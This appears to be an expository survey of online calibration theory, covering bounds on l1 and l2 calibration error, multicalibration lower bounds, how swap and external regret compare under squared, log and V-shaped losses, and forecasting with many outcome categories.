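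The best known upper bound on l1 error was of order $T^{2/3}$ from 1998 until 2025, when a paper by Dagan and co-authors reduced the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent below $2/3$, 0.662942. After a million rounds, this lowers the rate from 10,000 to about 9,500.

These forecasters gain their advantage by repairing biased buckets. Suppose the forecaster knows each day's probability. (A minimax argument removes this assumption later.) If the 0.40 bucket has had too much rain, the forecaster can help correct it by predicting 0.40 on a day whose probability is lower. Dai and Fishelson study these repairs through a board game that Dagan and co-authors introduced. The board is a row of $n$ cells, each standing for a range of probabilities. In each round, one player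 points to an empty cell and the other writes a plus (too many events) or a minus (too few) there. The second player may also erase minus signs to the left of the cell and plus signs to its right, because those are the buckets that the current day can repair. The signs left at the end represent bias that the forecaster could not remove.

If the second player can always keep the number of remaining signs after $t$ rounds to order $n^\alpha t^\beta$, with $\kappa=1-\alpha-\beta>0$, then some forecaster has an l1 error of order $T^{(2+\kappa)/(3+2\kappa)}$. Setting $\kappa=0$ would give the old exponent of $2/3$. Dai and Fishelson find a strategy with $\kappa\approx0.034$. The minimax step does not produce a practical algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) achieves an exponent below $2/3$ in polynomial time.

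Repairs work here because comparators without features cannot adjust for the difference when the forecaster announces 0.40 on a day with a 39% chance of rain. When $q_t$ is a feature, a comparator can predict $q_t$ and gain the squared difference from every such repair. This is why the $T^{1/3}$ lower bound for linear functions has no known counterpart for constants.

The progress on l1 error does not settle the rate under squared loss. A bound on the total of the absolute gaps does not limit how unevenly they are spread over the buckets, and a few badly calibrated buckets can dominate the sum of squares, so the new forecasters do not automatically improve on $T^{1/3}$. The conversion above also cannot turn an l1 lower bound into a proof that $T^{1/3}$ is optimal, because that would require $a=2/3$, which the new forecasters rule out. The largest exponent it could now give is $2\times0.662942-1\approx0.326$.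 A proof that $T^{1/3}$ is optimal without features would have to work with squared gaps directly.

### A lower bound for multicalibration

The hard instance with a cycle of hints goes back to Collina and colleagues, who used it in January 2026 to settle the rate of l1 multicalibration. For a collection of groups $g$ with values 0 and 1, this error is the largest value over the groups of

$$\sum_v\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}g(x_t,v)\,(v-y_t)\Big|.$$

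They prove that three groups are enough to force an error of order $T^{2/3}$, which matches the known upper bounds up to logarithms. With about $T^{1/3}$ different hints and a margin $\eta$ of order $T^{-1/3}$, the groups contain the rounds on which the forecast is

- at least $\eta$ above the hint,
- at least $\eta$ below the hint, or
- within $\eta$ of the hint.

If the forecaster often strays from the hints, its overshoots add up in one group and its undershoots in another. If it mostly stays close to them, noise accumulates in the group of near-honest forecasts. Each of the $T^{1/3}$ hints contributes a deviation of order $\sqrt{T^{2/3}}=T^{1/3}$, for a total of order $T^{2/3}$. Under ordinary calibration, the forecaster can lower its error by offsetting an overshoot with an undershoot in the same bucket. Multicalibration is strictly harder because the groups keep overshoots and undershoots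 separate.

These groups depend on the forecast as well as the context. Collina and colleagues prove the same rate, up to logarithms, for about $(\log T)^3$ groups that depend only on the context. They build them from Walsh functions, which are patterns of $+1$ and $-1$ on the grid of hints, similar to square waves of different frequencies. The error on these groups is small only if the forecasts are close to the hints on average, so the forecaster again has to accept the noise.

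By the same conversion as before, an l1 multicalibration error of order $T^{2/3}$ implies an l2 error of at least order $(T^{2/3})^2/T=T^{1/3}$, so the $T^{1/3}$ upper bounds for l2 multicalibration have the best possible exponent. Because swap regret under squared loss is at least as large as the l2 multicalibration error, this also gives a second proof of the $T^{1/3}$ lower bound for swap regret. If the features are the context-only groups and a constant, then every feature is 0 or 1 and there are only about $(\log T)^3$ of them, so external regret grows no faster than a power of $\log T$. Swap regret is still of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms.

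The number of binary features must grow with the horizon for this to work. Collina and colleagues note that with a fixed number $k$ of context-only groups, a forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each of the $2^k$ combinations of group memberships. The same idea applies to swap regret. With $k$ binary features, a linear rule gives a constant forecast for each combination, so it cannot gain more than the best constants chosen separately for each combination and bucket. Swap regret is therefore at most $2^k$ times the rate without features, and whether $T^{1/3}$ is optimal for a few binary features depends on the same open question as the case with no features. This bound does not apply to the two-feature lower bound, because the hint there takes about $T^{1/3}$ different values.

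*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, for independent samples from a fixed distribution, the known rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples for an l1 multicalibration error of $\varepsilon$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors, even when the number of groups grows only like a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For the l2 version, the optimal rate is $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$. Calibration alone needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples for an l1 error of $\varepsilon$ in this setting, because a learner can estimate the overall frequency and predict it for everyone.

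The l2 result also limits offline learning against swap rules. If the groups are features of a linear class, the excess risk is at least the l2 multicalibration error, so reaching an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ takes at least order $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ examples, up to logarithms. The earlier offline bound of $d/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ therefore has the optimal dependence on $\varepsilon$. Ordinary learning needs only $d/\varepsilon$ examples, so competing with swap rules takes more data even when no opponent reacts to the forecasts and the learner sees all its data before predicting.

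## How the gap changes with the loss

The gap between swap regret and external regret depends on the proper loss used to score the forecasts. Under a curved loss, such as squared loss, swap regret exceeds external regret by a power of $T$. Under a V-shaped loss, external regret is already of order $\sqrt T$, and swap regret is hardly larger. If the same forecasts must do well under many losses, the gap also depends on how much the losses can differ and on whether the comparators use features.

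### One smooth or Lipschitz loss

Let $L_p(p)$ be the lowest expected loss when the event has probability $p$. For a proper loss, this function is concave, and its *curvature* $w(p)$ is the rate at which its slope falls. When the true probability is $q$, announcing a nearby value $p$ adds about $\tfrac12w(p)(q-p)^2$ to the expected loss. For squared loss, $L_p(p)=p(1-p)$ and the curvature is 2 everywhere.

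Up to a factor of 2, a proper loss is Lipschitz exactly when its curvature is bounded, as Okoroafor shows. This is enough to extend the proof for squared loss. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the forecast, and let $a=|\Delta(p)-\Delta(q)|$, where $\Delta$ is again the difference that the outcome makes to the loss. In a single round, the bias term is at most $a$ in size, and the drift satisfies

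$$L_p(q)-L_p(p)\;\ge\;\frac{a^2}{4L}.$$

The drift is the area under a curve that rises from 0 to $a$ with a slope of at most $2L$, so it is at least the area of a triangle with height $a$ and base $a/(2L)$. A swap rule that could gain a lot from luck therefore also has a large expected loss, and the two effects cancel as they did for squared loss.

For a finite class $\mathcal F$, the resulting bound on swap regret is $L$ times the one for squared loss. External regret is much smaller, at most $\tfrac L2\log|\mathcal F|$ for any horizon, because Liu and colleagues prove that every such loss is $2/L$-mixable. Neither result requires the loss to be convex in the forecast. Squared loss belongs to this family, so no forecaster can achieve a swap regret exponent below $1/3$ for every loss in it, although a smaller exponent may be possible for a particular loss with little curvature.

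### Log loss and KL-calibration

The curvature of log loss is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at one half, 101 at 0.01, and unbounded near 0 and 1. The triangle argument fails because no constant $L$ works. Without features, the rate is still $T^{1/3}$ up to logarithms, as Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, prove. They define the *KL-calibration error*

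$$\mathrm{KLCal}_T=\sum_p n_p\left[\bar y_p\log\frac{\bar y_p}{p}+(1-\bar y_p)\log\frac{1-\bar y_p}{1-p}\right],$$

which replaces the squared gap in the l2 calibration error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By the earlier formula for proper losses, it equals swap regret against constants under log loss.

KL-calibration is a stricter standard than l2 calibration, especially for rare events. If a forecaster predicts a 50% chance of rain on 1,000 days and it rains on 52% of them, the l2 error is 0.4 and the KL error is 0.8. If the forecast is 1% and it rains on 3% of the days, the l2 error is again 0.4, but the KL error is 13.

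An evenly spaced grid is too coarse for such forecasts. With spacing $1/K$, rounding a probability of $1.5/K$ to $1/K$ adds about $1/(8K)$ to the expected log loss, whereas rounding near one half adds only about $1/K^2$. Luo and colleagues therefore use the grid

$$z_i=\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi i}{2K}\right),$$

with small changes at the two ends. Its spacing near $z$ is about $\frac\pi K\sqrt{z(1-z)}$, so the squared spacing shrinks at the same rate as the curvature grows. For $K=50$, neighbouring values are about 0.03 apart near one half, but the values near zero are about 0.001, 0.004 and 0.009.

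Their forecaster uses the Blum–Mansour reduction, but the random rounding has to change. If a copy recommends 0.002, rounding that preserves the average would announce 0.001 with probability $2/3$ and 0.004 with probability $1/3$. This increases the expected log loss by 0.23 if the event happens. A finer grid doesn't help, because the ratios between the first few grid values stay nearly the same. The new rule announces 0.004 with probability $2/3$, so the expected loss falls by 0.23 if the event happens and rises by only 0.001 if it doesn't. In general, the new rule adds at most order $1/K^2$ to the expected loss for either outcome.

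Each copy has an external regret of at most $\log(T+1)$ before rounding. Summing over the copies gives pseudo swap regret of order $K\log T+T/K^2$, which is $T^{1/3}(\log T)^{2/3}$ for the best $K$. Luo and colleagues prove an expected swap regret of order $T^{1/3}(\log T)^{5/3}$ for the forecasts actually drawn, but their minimax argument shows only that a suitable forecaster exists. External regret is of order $\log T$. The size of the gap is uncertain because, as with squared loss, no known lower bound for the setting without features is close to $T^{1/3}$.

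The rounding rule also works with features, although the paper treats only constants. Each copy gets the finite class $\mathcal F$ and announces the weighted average of the forecasts from the rules in $\mathcal F$. Under log loss, each copy's external regret is at most $\log|\mathcal F|$, even on fractional rounds. Pseudo swap regret is then of order $K\log|\mathcal F|+T/K^2$, or $T^{1/3}(\log|\mathcal F|)^{2/3}$ with the best $K$.

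### One V-shaped loss

A V-shaped loss has no curvature except at its threshold $v$, where the curvature is infinite. For $v=\tfrac12$, Okoroafor proves a lower bound on external regret using an opponent who divides the $T$ rounds into $d$ blocks of equal length, shows the forecaster the number of the current block, and decides every outcome with a fair coin. The class contains all $2^d$ rules that announce either 0 or 1 throughout each block.

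Whatever the forecaster announces, its expected loss is zero, since the V-shaped loss is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ with equal probability. In hindsight, the best rule picks the more common outcome in each block. A block has $T/d$ rounds, so this gains about $0.4\sqrt{T/d}$ on average, and the $d$ blocks together give

$$d\times0.4\sqrt{T/d}=0.4\sqrt{dT}\approx0.48\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal F|}.$$

With ten blocks and a million rounds, every forecaster has an expected external regret of at least about 1,260. Under squared loss, a forecaster can keep its regret against the same 1,024 rules to at most 3.5.

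Swap regret must be at least as large as external regret, but it need not be much larger, because most buckets are too far from the threshold for a comparator to gain from luck. For example, a bucket might contain 10,000 rounds with forecast 0.4, in each of which the event has a 40% chance. All forecasts below $\tfrac12$ have the same loss, so a replacement matters only if it crosses the threshold. Crossing increases the loss by 0.2 per round on average, or 2,000 in total, while luck typically changes the total by about 98. In a bucket of the same size with forecast 0.5 and fair coin flips, crossing doesn't change the average loss, and choosing the better side in hindsight gains about 40.

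More generally, let a bucket's forecast be at distance $a$ from the threshold, and suppose a rule crosses the threshold on $D$ of its rounds. The rule can gain about $\sqrt D$ from luck but loses $2aD$ on average, so its net gain is at most of order $1/a$. On a grid with spacing $1/N$, these gains add up to at most

$$N\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1N\right)\approx N\log N,$$

apart from the two buckets next to the threshold, which can contribute order $\sqrt T$. A grid of about $\sqrt T$ values keeps the whole sum near $\sqrt T$. With a finite class, Okoroafor's forecaster achieves realised swap regret of order $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal F|}$ up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound on external regret.

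Squared loss is an even mixture of V-shaped losses with thresholds from 0 to 1, so every bucket lies next to some thresholds. A swap comparator gains only about a quarter from luck in each bucket, but these gains add up, so swap regret grows with the number of buckets even though curvature keeps external regret small. Under a single V-shaped loss, the gain in the buckets next to the threshold dominates both regrets.

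### Convex losses that change from round to round

Without features, Hu and colleagues consider a more general game. In each round, the opponent picks the loss, which can be any convex function of the forecast that is 1-Lipschitz on $[0,1]$. Every such function is a mixture of distances $|p-v|$, up to a constant. These distances are also V-shaped, but they measure how far the forecast is from $v$, not just whether it is on the right side. The game includes median forecasting, where the loss is $|p-y|$.

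In this game the opponent can put a kink next to every bucket, which makes the choice of grid difficult. If the loss is always $|p-v|$ and $v$ lies halfway between two of $m$ evenly spaced values, rounding adds $T/(2m)$ to the regret. A finer grid reduces this term but increases the regret from random variation in the losses. When the forecast is $b$, the opponent can choose between $|p-b|$ and $|p-(b+\tfrac12)|$ with nearly equal probability. The best replacement in hindsight may then be $b+\tfrac12$, and switching to it gains order $\sqrt n$ in a bucket of $n$ rounds. Over $m$ equal buckets, the total is of order $\sqrt{mT}$. Balancing the two terms gives $T^{2/3}$, the best previously known rate.

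Hu and colleagues avoid this trade-off by using several grids at once. They first assume that the forecaster knows the distribution from which the opponent draws the next $v$. The forecaster rounds to a fine grid when this distribution is narrow and to a coarse grid when it is wide. A coarse grid creates fewer buckets, and it adds little loss in the wide case because the average loss is flatter near its minimum. They then remove the assumption and obtain a polynomial-time algorithm with expected swap regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$. This is optimal up to the logarithm because fair coin flips already force an external regret of order $\sqrt T$.

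### Many losses at once, without features

Without features, a forecaster can easily keep external regret low for many unknown users at once. The best constant forecast is the same under every proper loss, so the forecaster can follow the running average for all of them. Liu and colleagues report earlier work showing that external regret of order $L\log T$ is possible for all $L$-Lipschitz proper losses simultaneously.

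The running average fails for V-shaped losses because it is predictable. The earlier opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below $\tfrac12$. Against this opponent, the running average loses $\tfrac12$ in every round under the V-shaped loss with threshold $\tfrac12$. The best constant forecast has a total loss of at most zero, so external regret is at least $T/2$.

Adding noise solves this problem, but too much noise greatly increases the regret under squared loss. Frongillo and colleagues show this for an earlier method by Kleinberg and co-authors, which achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ for all bounded proper losses. If it never rains, that method forecasts a 100% chance of rain with probability at least 0.12 in each of about the first $\sqrt T$ rounds. Over a million rounds, this alone adds at least 119 to the expected squared loss.

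Frongillo and colleagues instead add noise with a variance of about $1/t$ to the running average in round $t$, and clip the result to $[0, 1]$. The variances add up to about $\log T$, so external regret under squared loss stays logarithmic. The noise also makes it hard enough to predict which side of any threshold the forecast will fall on that external regret stays at order $\sqrt T$ for the V-shaped loss with that threshold. The same bound holds for all bounded proper losses, since they are mixtures of V-shaped ones.

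Hu and Wu give a forecaster whose expected swap regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$ for all bounded proper losses simultaneously, and so for all users with bounded payoffs. This matches the rate for external regret up to a logarithmic factor. Hu and Wu could not have obtained this bound by bounding the $\ell_1$ calibration error, because no forecaster can guarantee an $\ell_1$ error of order $\sqrt T$.

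Much smaller swap regret is possible if all the losses have bounded curvature. Luo and colleagues prove that when the curvature is at most $G$, the swap regret against constants is at most $G$ times the l2 calibration error. A forecaster with low swap regret under squared loss therefore has swap regret of order $G\,T^{1/3}$ under all such losses, up to logarithms. KL-calibration extends the guarantee to losses whose curvature grows near 0 and 1 no faster than that of log loss. For all these losses, the exponent of $T$ is no larger than the one known methods achieve for squared loss alone.

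### Many losses at once, with features

Features make even external regret harder to control. For a finite set $\mathcal L$ of mixable proper losses, one forecaster can keep external regret to order $\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal L|)$. But for the set of all mixable proper losses, Liu and colleagues prove that every forecaster has external regret of at least order $T^{1/3}$ on some sequence under some loss in the set, even with only two linear comparators.

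Their opponent divides the game into $K$ phases of $n=T/K$ rounds. In phase $j$, the event has a fixed probability $v_j$, and the values $v_j$ are spaced $1/(10K)$ apart between 0.45 and 0.55. The features are $v_j+h$ and $v_j-h$, with $h=1/(100\sqrt n)$. One comparator always predicts the first feature and the other always predicts the second.

By chance, some phases have more events than expected and others fewer. Once the game is over, consider a loss with curvature $L$ within $h$ of $v_j$ for each phase with a surplus of events, and no curvature anywhere else. In those phases, the higher comparator beats the true probability by

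$$L\left(h|S_j|-\tfrac12nh^2\right),$$

where $S_j$ is the surplus. In the other phases, the loss is flat between $v_j$ and $v_j+h$, so the higher comparator loses nothing by being wrong. A second loss, with curvature only around the phases that have a shortage, favours the lower comparator in the same way.

The forecaster cannot prepare for both losses. Their sum is the same proper loss whatever the outcomes, and announcing $v_j$ minimises the expected value of this sum. Since $|S_j|$ is typically of order $\sqrt n$, the two regrets together grow by at least $L/500$ per phase on average. The intervals around the $v_j$ must not overlap, which limits the number of phases to order $T^{1/3}$. One of the two losses therefore gives an expected regret of at least $L\,T^{1/3}/2000$. This bound is only $0.05L$ after a million rounds, so here too the proof determines the exponent but gives little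 information about the size of the regret in practice.

Choosing the loss in hindsight has the same effect here as choosing between $q+s$ and $q-s$ in each bucket did in the swap regret lower bound. The comparator never changes, but under the chosen loss its deviations count only where they help. This would not work without features, because a constant forecast cannot stay close to all the $v_j$.

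Liu and colleagues also give a forecaster whose external regret is $T^{1/3}(\log|\mathcal F|)^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for all mixable proper losses. It applies exponential weights to pairs of a comparator and a threshold. For Lipschitz losses and a learning rate $\eta$, luck adds about $\eta$ to the regret bound for each threshold between the forecast and the comparator, while drift subtracts the distance from the forecast to the threshold. Only thresholds within $\eta$ of the forecast make a net positive contribution, and together they add order $L\eta^2$ per round. The total is of order $L\log|\mathcal F|/\eta+L\eta^2T$, and choosing $\eta$ to minimize it gives the stated rate. This forecaster can be deterministic, unlike any forecaster with low swap regret.

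### Why all bounded losses are too many

Liu and colleagues show that no forecaster has sublinear external regret for the set of all bounded proper losses, even against only the two rules $f_1(x)=x$ and $f_2(x)=x+\tfrac14$. Their proof uses V-shaped losses, shifted and rescaled so that a forecast on the right side of the threshold $v$ has zero loss. A forecast on the wrong side has loss $1-v$ if the event happens and $v$ if it does not.

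The opponent starts with the interval from $1/3$ to $5/12$ and decides every outcome with a fair coin. In each round:

1. The feature $x_t$ is the midpoint of the current interval.
2. If the event happens, the opponent keeps the lower half of the interval. Otherwise it keeps the upper half.

At the end, let $v$ be a threshold inside the last interval. Then $x_t$ is above $v$ in exactly the rounds where the event happened, so $f_1$ has zero loss under the V-shaped loss with threshold $v$. Likewise, $f_2$ has zero loss if the threshold is $v+\tfrac14$.

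The forecaster could match $f_1$ or $f_2$ by copying it, but its forecasts cannot depend on which threshold will count. The lower threshold is below $\tfrac12$ and the upper one is above it. A forecast of at least $\tfrac12$ loses at least $1/3$ under the lower threshold if the event does not happen, and a forecast below $\tfrac12$ loses at least $1/3$ under the upper threshold if it does. The event happens half the time, so the expected loss per round, averaged over the two thresholds, is at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac1{12}$. External regret is therefore at least $T/12$ under one of the losses.

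Okoroafor nevertheless achieves realised swap regret of order $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal F|}$ for all bounded proper losses at once, up to logarithms. The two results are compatible because Okoroafor requires the comparators to take only finitely many values. If there are $M$ possible values, two thresholds in the same gap between them, with no grid value in between either, separate forecasts in the same way. The forecaster thus has to consider only finitely many thresholds, and its regret is of order

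$$\sqrt{T(\log|\mathcal F|+\log M)}.$$

In the halving game, the comparators can take about $2^T$ different values, so $\log M$ is of order $T$ and the bound becomes linear in $T$.

The linear lower bound also needs users with implausibly precise thresholds, because the opponent's interval is narrower than $10^{-13}$ after 40 rounds. If all users had thresholds with at most three decimals, there would be only 1,001 V-shaped losses to consider, and a forecaster could keep external regret to order $\sqrt{T\log(1001\,|\mathcal F|)}$.

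### Where the polynomial gap closes

A fair comparison uses the same set of losses for both regrets. Okoroafor achieves swap regret of order $T^{1/3}(\log|\mathcal F|)^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for all convex 1-Lipschitz proper losses at once. The lower bound of Liu and colleagues does not apply to these losses because its proof uses losses whose curvature switches on and off up to $T^{1/3}$ times, while convexity limits the curvature's total rise and fall to 6.

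External regret under these convex losses is only logarithmic, although neither paper states this. Okoroafor writes each loss as a mixture, with total weight at most 5, of simple losses whose curvature is 1 on an interval and 0 outside it. An interval is determined by its two endpoints, so a grid of about $T^2$ simple losses approximates all the simple losses with a total error of constant order. Applying the bound for finitely many mixable losses to this grid gives external regret of order $\log|\mathcal F|+\log T$. The polynomial gap therefore remains for convex Lipschitz losses, even when the forecaster must handle all of them.

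If we drop convexity but keep the Lipschitz condition, external regret rises to order $T^{1/3}$, and swap regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The swap regret bound follows from rounding the comparators' forecasts to multiples of $1/\sqrt T$, which changes the total of any 1-Lipschitz loss over the game by at most $\sqrt T$, and then applying Okoroafor's bound for finitely many values. The two regrets therefore differ by a factor of at most $T^{1/6}$, up to logarithms, and could grow at the same rate.

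These rates apply when the loss stays the same for the whole game. *Swap omniprediction* also allows a different loss in each bucket, which is harder still. Luo and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and co-authors that no forecaster can achieve order $\sqrt T$ on this benchmark for all convex Lipschitz losses, even when the only comparators are the constants 0 and 1.

The table shows how the regrets grow with $T$, omitting logarithmic factors that multiply powers of $T$. In the features column, "yes" means a finite class of fixed size, except in the row for linear functions or where otherwise noted. "At most" marks upper bounds without a matching lower bound.

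| Losses | Features | External regret | Swap regret | Gap (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, linear functions | yes ($d$) | $d\log T$ | $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ | $(T/d)^{1/3}$ |
| Squared loss | yes | constant | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |
| Log loss | no | $\log T$ | at most $T^{1/3}$ | at most $T^{1/3}$ |
| One V-shaped loss | yes | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | logarithmic |
| Convex Lipschitz losses, changing each round | no | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | logarithmic |
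| All Lipschitz proper losses | no | $\log T$ | at most $T^{1/3}$ | at most $T^{1/3}$ |
| All bounded proper losses | no | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | logarithmic |
| All convex Lipschitz proper losses | yes | at most $\log T$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |
| All Lipschitz proper losses | yes | $T^{1/3}$ | at most $\sqrt T$ | at most $T^{1/6}$ |
| All bounded proper losses, comparators with finitely many values | yes | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | logarithmic |
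| All bounded proper losses, any comparators | yes | $T$ | $T$ | constant |

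## Outcomes with many categories

In the results so far, every event had two possible outcomes, and "dimension" meant the number of features $d$. Outcomes with $K$ categories, such as sun, cloud, rain and snow, add a second kind of dimension. A forecast is a list of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1, so only $n=K-1$ of them are free. The possible forecasts form an $n$-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two categories and a triangle for three. Even without features, the best known bounds on swap regret grow much faster with $T$ as $n$ increases, while external regret under squared loss stays logarithmic in $T$.

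### External regret stays logarithmic

The outcome is a vector $y_t$ with a 1 in the position of the category that occurred and zeros elsewhere. The squared loss is $\|p_t-y_t\|^2$, which for two categories is twice the squared loss used before. A simple forecaster, *follow the leader*, announces the average of all past outcomes.

Let $m_t$ be the total loss of the best constant forecast for the first $t$ rounds. Round $t$ raises it by exactly $(1-\frac1t)\|p_t-y_t\|^2$, so the external regret is

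$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\|p_t-y_t\|^2}{t}\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^T\frac1t\;\le\;2(1+\log T),$$

because the squared distance between two points of the simplex is at most 2. The number of categories does not appear. After a million rounds the bound is 30, whether there are three categories or 30,000.

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, prove the rate $\log T$ for all Lipschitz proper losses. They also show that a version of the V-shaped loss for $K$ categories forces external regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) achieves both rates with a single forecaster. The forecaster draws its forecast from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the past counts of each category, instead of announcing the running average. This adds noise of variance of order $1/t$, as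 the method of Frongillo and colleagues does for two categories.

### Why swap regret depends on the number of categories

As with two categories, swap regret against constants equals the $\ell_2$ calibration error, with the squared gaps now summed over the categories. But the number of buckets grows quickly with the number of categories. If all probabilities are multiples of one tenth, there are 11 possible forecasts for two categories, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. In general, a grid of width $\varepsilon$ has about $\varepsilon^{-n}$ points, and the Blum–Mansour reduction needs a separate copy of the learner for each point.

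Fishelson and colleagues extend their $T^{1/3}$ method to forecasts in any bounded convex set of dimension $n$. They choose the grid so that nearly every forecast $w$ lies in a small simplex whose $n+1$ corners are grid points. The forecaster rounds $w$ at random to one of these corners, which again adds only the rounding variance, of order $\varepsilon^2$.

To find such a grid, they lift each forecast $x$ to the height $\|x\|^2$, which produces a bowl-shaped surface, and approximate the bowl by a polytope. The vertical gap between the polytope and the bowl above a forecast $w$ equals the variance from rounding $w$, so a polytope that fits the bowl closely gives a grid with low rounding variance.

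Each copy has external regret of order $\log T$, so for a fixed $n$ the pseudo swap regret is at most of order

$$\varepsilon^{-n}\log T+\varepsilon^2T.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms are equal when $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. Each is then

$$T\cdot T^{-2/(n+2)}=T^{\,n/(n+2)}.$$

The rate is the familiar $T^{1/3}$ for two categories ($n=1$), $\sqrt T$ for three, and $T^{9/11}$ for ten. The same argument works for any loss that is smooth and strongly convex in the forecast. If the loss is strongly convex but has kinks, random rounding no longer removes the term of order $\varepsilon$, and the rate becomes $T^{n/(n+1)}$.

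### Avoiding the grid

With hundreds of categories, $T^{n/(n+2)}$ is almost linear in $T$. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) presents the first forecaster that, for any fixed accuracy, needs only polynomially many rounds in $K$. It runs several simple forecasters based on different lengths of history instead of using a grid, and each day it announces the forecast of one chosen at random.

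The forecasters form $L$ levels. The window for level 1 is the whole game, divided into $H$ equal pieces. During each piece, level 1 announces the average outcome over the earlier pieces. Each piece is then a window for level 2, which follows the same procedure within it, and so on. The pieces at level $L$ are single rounds, so $T=H^L$.

Suppose the outcomes of nine rounds are AAABBBCCC, with $H=3$ and $L=2$. Level 1 makes poor forecasts, because each piece differs from the ones before. But level 2 starts over in each piece, so after one round it forecasts the rest of the piece perfectly. An opponent can make the outcomes vary a lot at some time scales, but not at every one.

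Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, show that this method, which they call TreeCal in a slightly simplified form, is a case of the reduction that Dagan and colleagues designed for large action sets. Each level is just follow the leader. For squared loss, the analysis takes only a few steps:

1. Treat each piece at each level as its own bucket. If two pieces have the same forecast, merging their buckets can only reduce swap regret.
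2. Within a window, the forecasts are running averages of the pieces' average outcomes. By the external regret bound above, their average squared error is at most the variance between the pieces plus $2(1+\log H)/H$.
3. The variances between pieces, added up over all levels, equal the total variance of the outcomes, which is less than 1.
4. The forecaster uses each level with probability $1/L$.

Together these steps give

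$$\frac{\mathrm{PSReg}_T}{T}\;\le\;\frac1L+\frac{2(1+\log H)}H.$$

The bound does not depend on $K$. An $L$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ and an $H$ slightly larger than $1/\varepsilon$ suffice to bring the average regret below $\varepsilon$, so the number of rounds is $e^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best choice is 12 levels with 942 pieces per window, which takes about $5\times10^{35}$ rounds. The grid method needs about $\varepsilon^{-(n+2)/2}$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, which at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is fewer for up to about 70 categories.

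(These bounds count rounds by probability. To control the error of the forecasts actually drawn, both papers have the forecaster keep the same distribution for many rounds in a row, so that the draws average out.)

### Small squared error can hide large mistakes

With many categories, low swap regret under squared loss is a weak guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 categories a probability of 0.001, but only the first 500 ever occur, equally often. The gap between forecast and actual frequency is 0.001 in every category, so the squared gaps add up to 0.001, while the absolute gaps add up to 1. Someone betting on whether the outcome is among the first 500 categories would see a forecast of 50% for something that always happens.

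Protecting every user with bounded payoffs therefore requires a small $\ell_1$ calibration error. Peng bounds this error with the same levels but measures spread by entropy instead of variance. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared $\ell_1$ gap is at most twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy of the outcomes is at most $\log K$, so an average $\ell_1$ error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ levels. The method needs $K^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)}$ rounds, while earlier methods needed $(1/\varepsilon)^{\Omega(K)}$.

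The large exponent is partly unavoidable. Peng proves that every forecaster needs at least about $K^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds to reach an $\ell_1$ error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring lower-order factors in the exponent. In the proof, the opponent divides the categories into blocks. In the first block, one randomly chosen category keeps a fixed share of the probability for a long interval before another random category replaces it. Each later block does the same on a shorter time scale, within the intervals of the block before it.

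The forecaster may even know each day's true probabilities. If it announces them, it never uses the same forecast in two long intervals, so errors from one interval cannot cancel those from another. To make them cancel, it would have to announce a forecast that suits a later interval, but it cannot guess which category will be chosen then. So no forecaster can guarantee an $\ell_1$ error of $T^{1-\delta}$ times a polynomial in $K$, with the same $\delta>0$ for every $K$.

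Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues strengthen this for small $\varepsilon$ by showing that the forecaster needs more than $\exp\big(c\min\{K^{1/14},\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\big)$ rounds, for some constant $c>0$. Their opponent may choose any point of the simplex as the outcome, not just a single category. A known lower bound on swap regret in games with many actions limits how quickly a forecaster can become calibrated, because best responses to calibrated forecasts have low swap regret.

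A similar bound holds for the Euclidean length of the gap when outcomes are vectors in a unit ball. The bound also covers squared loss, because the average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap. When the dimension is high enough, reducing average swap regret to $\varepsilon$ takes more than $\exp(c\,\varepsilon^{-1/14})$ rounds.

### Harmonic weights

In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, replaced the levels with a simpler rule that reduces the exponent. The forecaster takes two weighted averages:

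1. After each round $s$, it stores a forecast $p_s$, the weighted average of all outcomes so far. The latest outcome has weight 1, the one before it $\tfrac13$, then $\tfrac15$ and so on, rescaled to add up to 1.
2. In the next round, it draws one of the stored forecasts, using the same weights. The latest has weight 1, the one before it $\tfrac13$, and so on.

These weights give roughly equal influence to outcomes from 10 to 20 rounds ago, 20 to 40 rounds ago and 40 to 80 rounds ago. They therefore cover all time scales, as the levels did, but without fixed windows. The forecaster does not need to know the horizon.

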